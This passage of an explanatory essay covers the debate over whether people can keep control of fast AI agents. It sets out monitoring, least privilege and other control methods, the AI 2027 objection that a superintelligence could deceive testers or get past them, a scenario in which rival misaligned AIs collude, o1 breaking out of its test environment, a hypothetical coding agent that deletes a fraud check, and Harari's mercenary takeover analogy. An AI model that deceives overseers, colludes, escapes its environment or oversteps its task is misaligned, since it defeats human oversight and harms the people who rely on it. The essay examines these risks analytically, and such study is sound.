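The essay answers that people will have AI too, and that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people who are using AI. It concedes that people are slow, and that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than follow its advice. But it argues that few real tasks are like chess, because most don't require long, fast calculations or quick reactions. For the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part while people keep control of the whole.

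On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They put little weight on existing tests of persuasion because the subjects had so little to lose by being persuaded. In one evaluation, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

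Even if both predictions are right, they only partly answer premise 2, about speed, because the slow executive can't keep up with her staff however good her judgement is. AI assistants could help her notice a bad contract sooner, but if she also let them decide what to do about it, she would be like the chess player who follows the machine's advice.

### Control without approving every action

Like Aguirre, Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve every action rarely works in practice. They see it as one extreme. The other is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs. They want most control to come from methods in between, many of which engineers already use for other machines and software.

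| Method | How it limits an AI system | When people have to spend time |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Inspectors assess how well the system meets its stated goals | Before release and at intervals afterwards |
| Monitoring | An alert tells a person that the system is behaving unexpectedly | While the system runs, after an alert |
| Fail-safes and circuit breakers | The system goes to a safe state when it malfunctions, or stops when it crosses a set threshold | Mostly beforehand |
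| Least privilege | The system has only the access its task requires | Beforehand |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that code meets its specification | Beforehand |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system has done | Afterwards |

These methods take human time, as stated in premise 3, but people spend most of it before the system acts, as with the fuel injector, or afterward. Monitoring is the main exception, since someone has to respond to an alert while the agent is still working. Undoing an action also requires someone to discover it before the damage spreads.

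The essay also lists newer ideas, such as systems that learn when to refer a decision to a person, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable but less reliable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work, much as factory work came to include monitoring and programming machines.

Several of these methods work best when the job is narrow. Formal verification can prove that a program does what its specification requires, but it would be very hard to write a specification for everything a general office assistant might do. Manheim and Homewood raised the same difficulty about limits that engineers build in beforehand. Least privilege is easier to adapt. An agent that books travel needs a payment card with a spending limit, but not the company's bank password.

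Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment as the main defence partly because an AI model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords. More information about the user would help, but giving it to the model would break the rule of least privilege and create a new risk of leaks. They would rather rely on email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems. They expect the same defences to help against an AI pursuing a misaligned goal, because it would have to get past them too.

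### Why firms might keep control

These methods cost money and slow firms down, so the argument holds only if firms also have reasons to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of those reasons to come from the market, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They want regulation to fill the gaps. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took orders too literally would therefore fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. Their main answer to premise 1 is that although AI may act as an agent, organisations decide how much it may do on its own and can extend its freedom in stages.

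Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, did better than its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. The two authors think safety caused much of the difference. That is plausible, but the sample is very small, and Cruise's case shows the power of regulators at least as much as that of the market.

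They also give the counterexample of social media companies, which have arguably neglected safety without the market correcting them, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. Harm from an AI agent would be easier to trace if the agent wiped a customer's database, as with a car crash, than if it gave slightly biased advice to millions of people, as with a social media feed.

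Yudkowsky worries that an agent could behave well in tests only until it had enough power to stop pretending, in which case extending its freedom in stages would not work. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one." Developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and add further defences outside the system. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is zero.

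On premise 4, they assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, but it barely weakens the argument about control, which depends on the methods in the table working on AI and on firms using them, whether or not AI resembles electricity.

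### The reply on superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project also published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. The group answered the essay later that year in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

The group answered the complaint that intelligence is poorly defined with a joke from a 2017 paper, which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if it may make no sense to ask whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

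The group also saw no reason why human ability should be the limit. It suggested that people in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. By 2010 they would have said the same of the best individual amateurs, known as superforecasters, and by 2020 of teams of superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded that the reply mostly failed to address their argument. They had claimed that forecasting is unlike chess, where a huge amount of computation gives a decisive advantage. They think a trained team with relatively simple tools can forecast almost as accurately as possible. They had never said that biology fixes human ability. In their view, better data and tools make better forecasts possible, and AI will improve human forecasters as well as compete with them.

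This version can be tested as long as the tools stay simple. If a human team could keep up only by using an AI as good as its rival and copying most of that AI's answers, a tie would be weak evidence that the people were contributing anything.

The AI Futures Project also argued that even if superintelligence is impossible, people may face AI systems as capable as the brightest humans, "operating many times faster than us and mass-produceable at will." This is close to Aguirre's example of a slow executive. An account of how good people can become at forecasting doesn't answer this argument, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their methods of control.

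### The reply on control without alignment

The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better ones. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. It grants that such methods might work indefinitely if AI stayed limited and did not act as an agent. But it expects AI to become much more capable, and ordinary security to fail when that happens.

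The group borrows an illustration from the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that everyone's adversary is either the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad or somebody else. A good password stops ordinary attackers, but Mossad will find another way in. Ordinary security assumes that defenders know which programs are on their side, that attackers have fewer resources than a state, and that attackers will never overturn the legal order. A hostile superintelligence might break all of these assumptions. The group says that the CIA presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry that its employees are Russian spies. It concludes that people should make sure a superintelligence doesn't want to harm them in the first place.

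The comparison with spies also gives some support to the view that AI can be governed like other technologies. Intelligence agencies cannot be certain that their staff are loyal, so they restrict what each person can see, a practice known in computer security as least privilege. This support is limited because spies think no faster than the people who hunt them, and an agency can usually keep operating after it discovers one.

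Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to strengthen defenders by detecting deception and finding security flaws before attackers do. The AI Futures Project responds that this fails if the defenders' AI is also misaligned. In the worst branch of its scenario, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. The project accepts that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned.

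The group is also less confident about firms. Shortly before the group wrote its reply, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update instructed it to avoid political correctness. The company took it down briefly, then restored it. The group infers from this and similar cases that the most aggressive companies will set the pace, regardless of what careful hospitals do. The episode shows that a large company can release an AI product without the staged testing that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It is weaker evidence that a company would be as careless with an agent in charge of something critical. The group also thinks that military competition, which the essay leaves out, will discourage governments from restraining the civilian firms their armed forces depend on.

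Narayanan and Kapoor maintained their position on control in their September 2025 guide. They wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. That is why they wrote so little about self-improving AI, although the AI Futures Project regards it as the central disagreement.

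As the essay says, rewriting its own code would not give an AI access to a bank. But a bank employee could give it access, and the AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to influence bureaucracies to remove obstacles. The essay's prediction about persuasion is therefore more important than its brevity suggests. Outside limits have a good chance of holding if AI is no better than people at getting others to act against their own interests, but if it is much better, people may remove the limits themselves.

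The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, says that nobody has solved alignment even for current systems and that tests will miss some misalignment. Both sides therefore want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. The *AI 2027* side expects that, without alignment, other control mechanisms will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep helping.

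### What they have written about agents in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since measured how reliable agents are. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they and colleagues including Stephan Rabanser, also at Princeton, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency: whether an agent does the same thing each time
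- robustness: whether it copes with changed conditions
- predictability: whether it knows when it is likely to fail
- safety: how bad its failures are

The team tested agents based on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. In a February 2026 post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that accuracy had risen substantially over 18 months of model releases while reliability had improved only modestly. Scores for getting the same outcome on repeated attempts ranged from 30 to 75 per cent. Most agents handled server crashes well but did much worse with reworded instructions. On one of the two sets of tasks, most models were no better than chance at telling their correct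 answers from their wrong ones.

The finding about confidence counts against one of the control methods in the 2025 essay, which is to have the system refer difficult decisions to a person. The system can do this only if it can tell which decisions are difficult, and these agents mostly could not.

In March 2026 the team sent its findings to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The filing argues that an agent can be a security threat without being misaligned or under attack. An airline's agent might approve three of five identical refund requests and refuse the other two, so the airline would not be enforcing its own policy. The filing also distinguishes augmentation, in which a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, in which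 nobody does. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation. The team thinks agents working autonomously in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of the time, and said that no agent came close at the time of the filing.

Speed makes that standard harder to meet. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day fails 100 times a day at 90 per cent reliability, once a day at 99.9 per cent, and once every 100 days at 99.999 per cent. If it works ten times as fast and is no more reliable, people have ten times as many failures to find and repair each day.

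The filing recommends that firms set reliability thresholds an agent must meet before it leaves the test environment, test it again after updates, report incidents as pilots do, and make its actions reversible. These are the essay's methods applied to agents, and the February post still uses the normal-technology framework to explain why agents have affected the economy only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor have not abandoned their view, then, though their tone has changed somewhat. In September 2025 they said that control did not seem particularly hard, and six months later the filing called reliability risks "at present, largely unchecked." The two statements are compatible because people may not be using the controls available to them, but a prediction that firms will keep control depends on whether firms use those controls.

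The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so it cannot show how reliable later agents are. Rabanser and colleagues also say they might be wrong, because their choice of measures is partly subjective and because accuracy might become so high that unpredictable failures stop mattering. If reliability kept rising at a constant rate, it would reach 100 per cent in about three years. They doubt this rate will hold, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

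### What would change their minds

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor said their view would have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people. They thought their framework might still help if such systems arrived more gradually. In a note to their guide, they added that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Their account of why people can stay in charge would also be undermined if either of their two predictions failed, with AI clearly beating trained teams at forecasting world events or beating people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

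High benchmark scores would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, because they think such tests are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Both sides said in 2025 that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

The *AI 2027* team has said less about what would persuade them that control is enough. Since they accept that control might work indefinitely on limited systems, a long period in which AI stayed near human level would move them towards the other side. When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025 their forecasts had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. They might also accept handing important decisions to AI systems once somebody has rigorously shown those systems to be aligned or adequately controlled, though the joint statement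 doesn't specify what that would involve.

The arrival of strong AGI would be a clear test of the two views, but if *AI 2027* is right, control would already be failing by then. Both sides have therefore agreed to work on measures that could show earlier which future is more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to have large effects outside the laboratory.

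## Whether AI systems are agents, and whether they have to be

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to decide how much an AI system may do on its own. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI differs from every earlier technology because it can make decisions itself. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he argued that people decide what to print with a printing press and which cities to bomb with an atom bomb, but an AI could decide both, and eventually which new AIs to develop. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that a person with a knife chooses whether to cut salad or commit murder, while AI is a knife that can choose for itself.

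Harari told the same audience that AIs have no body or mind, and that there is no evidence they feel anything. But he also said they can acquire a will to survive, and compared them to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, according to legend, were hired by a British king to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. Harari also gave the example of an AI managing a bank account. It could do that just by selecting payments, but to behave like the mercenaries it would have to form a plan against its employer.

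Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, called an earlier version of Harari's claim erroneous in *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025). In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own behaviour and reflects on itself, and current machines can do none of this. She wants people to treat AI as an advanced tool that serves goals they have set. Her position is partly a recommendation, and people could accept it and still fail to keep control of AI.

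She also worries about who gets the blame, because talk of machine agency takes agency from individuals and gives it to machines or, more accurately, to the people who design and control them. A bank that refuses a loan might tell the customer that the AI decided, even though the bank chose the system, set its goal and could have had an employee review each refusal.

The worry is reasonable, but people can hold the bank responsible without denying that its system selects actions. Aguirre points out that the law already holds owners of wild animals strictly liable, which means that no one has to prove fault. A tiger's owner can't avoid liability by saying that the tiger decided to bite. He would apply the same rule to developers of the most dangerous AI. Harari urged leaders at Davos to decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons. If governments did so, it would be harder to hold firms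 responsible, because a firm might put a risky business in the name of an AI that owned almost nothing.

### Having intentions and selecting actions

Harari and Margaryan are partly answering different questions. Margaryan asks whether a system has intentions of its own, while Harari's knife example requires only that a system select actions nobody specified. Comparing three machines helps to show which of these properties matters for control.

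A thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself, so in a very minimal sense it selects actions. But anyone who knows the temperature and the setting can predict what it will do next.

A trading program follows a rule its owner wrote, such as buying a share when the price falls far enough below its recent average. The program sets the time and size of each order, and may place thousands of orders before anyone reads one. The owner knows the rule but not the future market conditions, so the orders can be surprising. The program could bankrupt its owner, even though hardly anyone would say that it intends anything.

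Suppose a developer gives a coding agent the day-long task of making an online shop's checkout page load twice as fast. The agent chooses which files to read, what to measure and what to rewrite. It might find that the fraud check is the slowest part of the page and remove it, although nobody told it to do that or thought to forbid it. If the new version goes live before a person notices, the shop will accept fraudulent orders whether or not the agent intended any harm.

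LawZero, a nonprofit working on safer AI designs, treats agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. The three machines differ in all of them.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Turning the heating on or off | Corrects the temperature in one fixed way | Compares two numbers |
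| Trading program | Placing and cancelling orders | Follows a rule for making a profit | Calculates quickly, but only about prices |
| Coding agent | Changing files, running programs, perhaps using the internet | Tries another approach when one fails | Solves many kinds of problem |

Engineers can change one of these without changing the others. A coding agent without internet access is just as intelligent but can do less damage.

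Wiener's argument about time already applies to the trading program, which selects actions faster than people can check them. Aguirre's argument about a willing agent also requires only this speed. His argument about an unwilling agent requires a system that keeps pursuing a goal when its supervisors interfere, but such a system need not have intentions in Margaryan's sense. A chess program, for example, responds to each new defence with a new attack, and it can beat its opponent without understanding what winning is. So even if Margaryan is right about intention, and Samuel was right about will, AI agents would be no easier to stop.

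Her objection applies more strongly to the comparison with mercenaries, who had ambitions before the king hired them. Anyone who expects the same of AI has to explain where its ambitions would come from. The examples also weaken premise 4, that no earlier technology combined agency with speed, because trading programs have long combined speed with a little agency. The coding agent is new because it can take many more actions and can find another approach when it gets stuck.

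### How a current agent works

A current agent consists of a model, a set of tools and an ordinary computer program that connects them. The model is a large neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The connecting program makes this possible by running a loop:

1. The program sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools, such as one that reads files and one that runs commands.
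2. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, written in a format the program recognises.
3. The program checks the request against its settings, then carries it out, refuses it or waits for a person to approve it.
4. The program adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the agent reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

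Suppose a developer reports that some invoices are wrong by a penny. The model requests a search for the code that calculates tax, and the program returns the names of three files. The model requests the contents of one, which show that the code rounds each item before adding up the total. It requests a correction and then a test run. Two tests of the refund system now fail, so in the next cycle the model requests the refund code. The developer never mentioned refunds, but feedback from the tests led the agent to them, and Wiener said people depend on feedback too.

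Whether a model is a tool or an agent can depend on a setting in step 3. If the program waits for approval of every request, a person decides each use; otherwise, the same model works alone. A programmer can write a basic version of the loop in a few dozen lines of code, so customers may turn a model sold only for answering questions into an agent.

The loop is also a good place to set limits, because every action has to pass through ordinary code that engineers can inspect. The limits are weaker when one permission covers many actions. For example, an agent allowed to run any command on a computer can do nearly everything the computer can do.

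Removing the tools would not remove what the model has learned. Developers train models on long tasks and reward success, which favours persistence and finding ways around obstacles. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs therefore tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. It mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That is evidence that the model was persistent in its task, but not that it had an unrelated ambition.

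### Tool AI and the pressure to turn it into an agent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build advanced AI that never acts. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded, for assuming that any such AI would be an agent. His essay, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, used Google Maps as an example. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it, and deceiving the driver would serve no purpose because the software isn't designed to make the driver go a particular way.

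Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two instructions. The first, which they share, is to calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software, so Karnofsky expected that they could do the same with very advanced AI. People could ask such a tool how to build a safe agent, and test its answer before relying on it.

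Karnofsky was largely right that recommending an action can be separated from carrying it out, since a language model only proposes actions and other code executes them. Explaining the recommendation has turned out to be harder. Programmers chose the factors by which Google Maps scores a route, but much of the reason for a neural network's recommendation lies in billions of numbers that nobody can read. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a tool that has to find ways to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, curing all diseases and killing everybody. Any user would spot the problem with the second plan, but might miss a problem in a plan whose summary left out the main drawback.

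A tool might also recommend that its user turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the user has, including the AI itself. The tool can therefore make this recommendation without wanting anything. The user can refuse, but may not want to if the plan would save a month of work.

Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that better security was the way to stop them. He was thinking of a reckless programmer who lets a powerful AI loose, and did not foresee that selling agents would become a normal business.

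The pseudonymous writer Gwern foresaw that AI tools would be turned into agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that first appeared in the 2010s. Gwern argued that people want to be at their destination rather than to get directions from Google Maps. Waiting for a person also slows a system down. If human approval takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, faster computing can at most double its speed. In chess contests that allowed computer help, people at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

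Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more when it can choose what to examine and what to try. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing games of its own, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Gwern added that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should perform at least as well as any tool.

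This second argument doesn't establish that more intelligent AI needs the power to act in the outside world. It may need to choose its own training examples or decide how long to work on a problem, but a system can do both without permission to send email or access to a bank account. AlphaGo's practice moves, for example, affected only a simulated board. An agent that can hold back may also fail to do so, and a customer might prefer a tool for that reason. The commercial argument, as Gwern made it, is stronger. He expected people to prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse, which is a sensible exception, and thought that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow their adoption.

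### Three ways to limit agency

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that general ability could come from many separate AI services. One might translate documents, another design molecules and another check software, each with a limited task and budget. People would combine them as needed, and no single system would need a long-term goal. Gwern summarises Drexler as saying that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. So far, though, companies have mostly sold the same general model for translation, programming and planning a holiday. Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated."

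Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build AI models that neither act nor have goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and a second would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Both would keep track of their uncertainty.

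Today's models first learn to imitate human writing, then receive rewards for answers people approve of. Bengio and his team think both stages could instil goals nobody intended. A model that imitates people might act as if it wanted to survive, because people usually do, and a model rewarded for approval might learn to flatter or deceive. LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, calls this "implicit agency". Its training method would distinguish whether somebody made a claim from whether the claim is true, so that the system could learn from human text without adopting its opinions.

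It would also ignore the effects of the system's own answers. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, and customers who read the prediction withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Developers who rewarded the AI for being right would then be rewarding it for causing bank failures. Under the 2025 proposal, the AI would avoid this by predicting what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence.

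A Scientist AI could help researchers form hypotheses or design more advanced AI safely. Its most relevant use here is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Such a guardrail could act without waiting for a person, but a faster agent would need a stricter limit on the risk of each action. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day could run up to about a 1 per cent risk of disaster each day.

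In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain conditions hold. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) explains that to do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and that nothing in its training would push it to do so. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also applies only if real training meets its assumptions, which LawZero has proposed experiments to test.

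Aguirre would allow developers to build agents, but not ones that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. A self-driving car is also capable and narrow, but it is autonomous. A personal assistant could be general and autonomous if it was not too capable. Aguirre would put strict liability on developers who combine all three properties and treat those who leave one out more leniently. This would give firms a financial reason not to combine all three, which Karnofsky's proposal lacked.

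The three properties are hard to keep apart. Aguirre admits in a note that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others, and that people might easily make a very capable general system autonomous. The agent loop is one way to do this. He suggests training models to have a limited ability to plan or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the loop harder to misuse, but would also remove much of what customers pay for.

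### What companies have sold since 2025

Gwern's prediction has held up well. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. A month later Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which reads and changes a developer's files and runs commands, and in July OpenAI added a general agent to ChatGPT. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code people planned or checked, but few firms would give so much work to a system that needed approval for every step.

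Demand explains much of this. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" and said that agents' abilities had grown exponentially. His own organisation, LawZero, set out to build AI that does not act, but now says it is researching agentic extensions of its predictor. The extended systems would be agents, though building them on an honest predictor might well make them safer than others.

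Companies still sell chatbots that answer questions, and they have put limits on their agents. Operator handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and Claude Code by default asked permission before it changed files or ran most commands. Users could turn many of these requests off, so companies have let customers decide how much autonomy to allow. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will set the limits. It also fits Gwern's expectation that people will loosen them, since every request for permission takes up the customer's time.

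### The November 2026 dispute

By late 2026 the leaders of AI companies were arguing in public about how much decision-making people should give to AI. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied largely on unnamed sources. It also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people should turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. It noted his view that people would want to stay in charge of many other decisions, even if an AI would make them better.

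Leaders of rival companies took the opposite position, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, *Newsweek*).

Anthropic rejected the description of its position. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei wrote the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

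Amodei said the article had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports his complaint that rivals repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with that criticism. Amodei was criticising his competitors, but OpenAI does sell agents too, which supports his point.

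People who favour handing more decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. This argument works for cars because they make millions of similar journeys, a crash harms relatively few people, and engineers can correct the fault afterwards. Nobody could collect such statistics on an AI that ran a country's economy, because there would be only one economy and a mistake could take years to show.

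It may also be hard to give AI the tasks of government without letting it govern. A government could let AI assess tax returns, then benefit claims, then planning applications, and each step might save money and reduce errors. Ministers would keep their legal powers but understand less and less of what their departments did. Harari described a similar fear in comments that Castro quotes, saying he worries less about killer robots than about a time when people no longer understand finance, politics or science. This could happen without any AI seizing power or having intentions of its own.

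Amodei makes an exception for one task, building the next generation of AI. He thinks companies may need to slow or stop this work if people cannot supervise it properly, because AI that improved itself too independently could advance too fast for people to control or adapt to.

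## How much faster AI systems think and work

Amodei's worry about AI that builds its own successors is partly about speed, and premise 2 is that advanced AI will think many times faster than people. Estimates and measurements range from 10,000 times faster to more than 20 times slower. Much of the spread comes from people using "fast" for three different things: serial speed (the pace of a single line of thought), throughput (the combined output of many copies) and the time to finish a task.

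Tokens per second is a convenient measure of a language model's serial speed, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model has to produce tokens in order because each one depends on those before it. How long a system needs to finish a task also depends on how many steps it takes and how long it waits for other programs.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published figures on how models handle office work such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens a second, which takes about 25 minutes, and running its tools took another 3 minutes. A hundred copies could prepare a hundred presentations in about the same 28 minutes, which would raise throughput a hundredfold without making any single presentation ready sooner.

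### The 10,000-fold estimate

The best-known large figure comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who explain it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on their book's website. A transistor, the tiny switch from which engineers build computer chips, can switch on and off billions of times a second. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 switches, one after another. Then

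*1,000,000,000 switches per second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000.*

At that ratio, an hour equals about 14 months of thinking without sleep. The 3.5-hour human response in the earlier example would give such a mind four years to prepare, and it could do the 100 hours of harmful work in 36 seconds.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a statement about what is physically possible, not as a forecast or an estimate of how many switches a full simulation of a neuron would need. They first describe a simple machine in which each neuron is either firing or not, and fixed wiring determines which neurons fire next. It would run at the speed of its transistors, but it probably couldn't do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in strength and shape, and the machine couldn't learn. They therefore allow 1,000 switches in a row for each spike, which they consider generous.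 The figure excludes the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Scientists have not agreed on how much computation that takes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further steps in series.

The conclusion would hold even if that guess were much too low. If each spike took 100,000 switches in a row, the ratio would still be 100, twice the figure in Aguirre's story of the slow executive. But the calculation counts only steps that must happen in order. A brain's neurons all work at the same time, so a machine like this would need enough circuitry to run all of them at once. The estimate doesn't include how much circuitry that would take or what it would cost.

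### Why a chip's clock speed can mislead

The AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) had criticised this kind of comparison before the book came out, in a post called *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Yudkowsky had used an earlier version in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Erdil's objection was that one tick of a chip's clock is far too short for the chip to do anything useful. He worked through the delays on an A100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, whose clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second:

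- Reading from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
- Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks.
- A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
- A large model might have 100 layers with two such multiplications in each, all in sequence. That makes 200 multiplications, which take 20 milliseconds.

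The model takes those 20 milliseconds for every token, so it produces about 50 tokens a second. That is some 28 million ticks per token, or about the time a fast neuron takes to fire twice. In a comment under the post, Erdil estimated that 50 tokens are roughly 20 words, while a person typing quickly writes about one word a second. By that comparison, the model is about 20 times as fast as a person, rather than 10,000 times.

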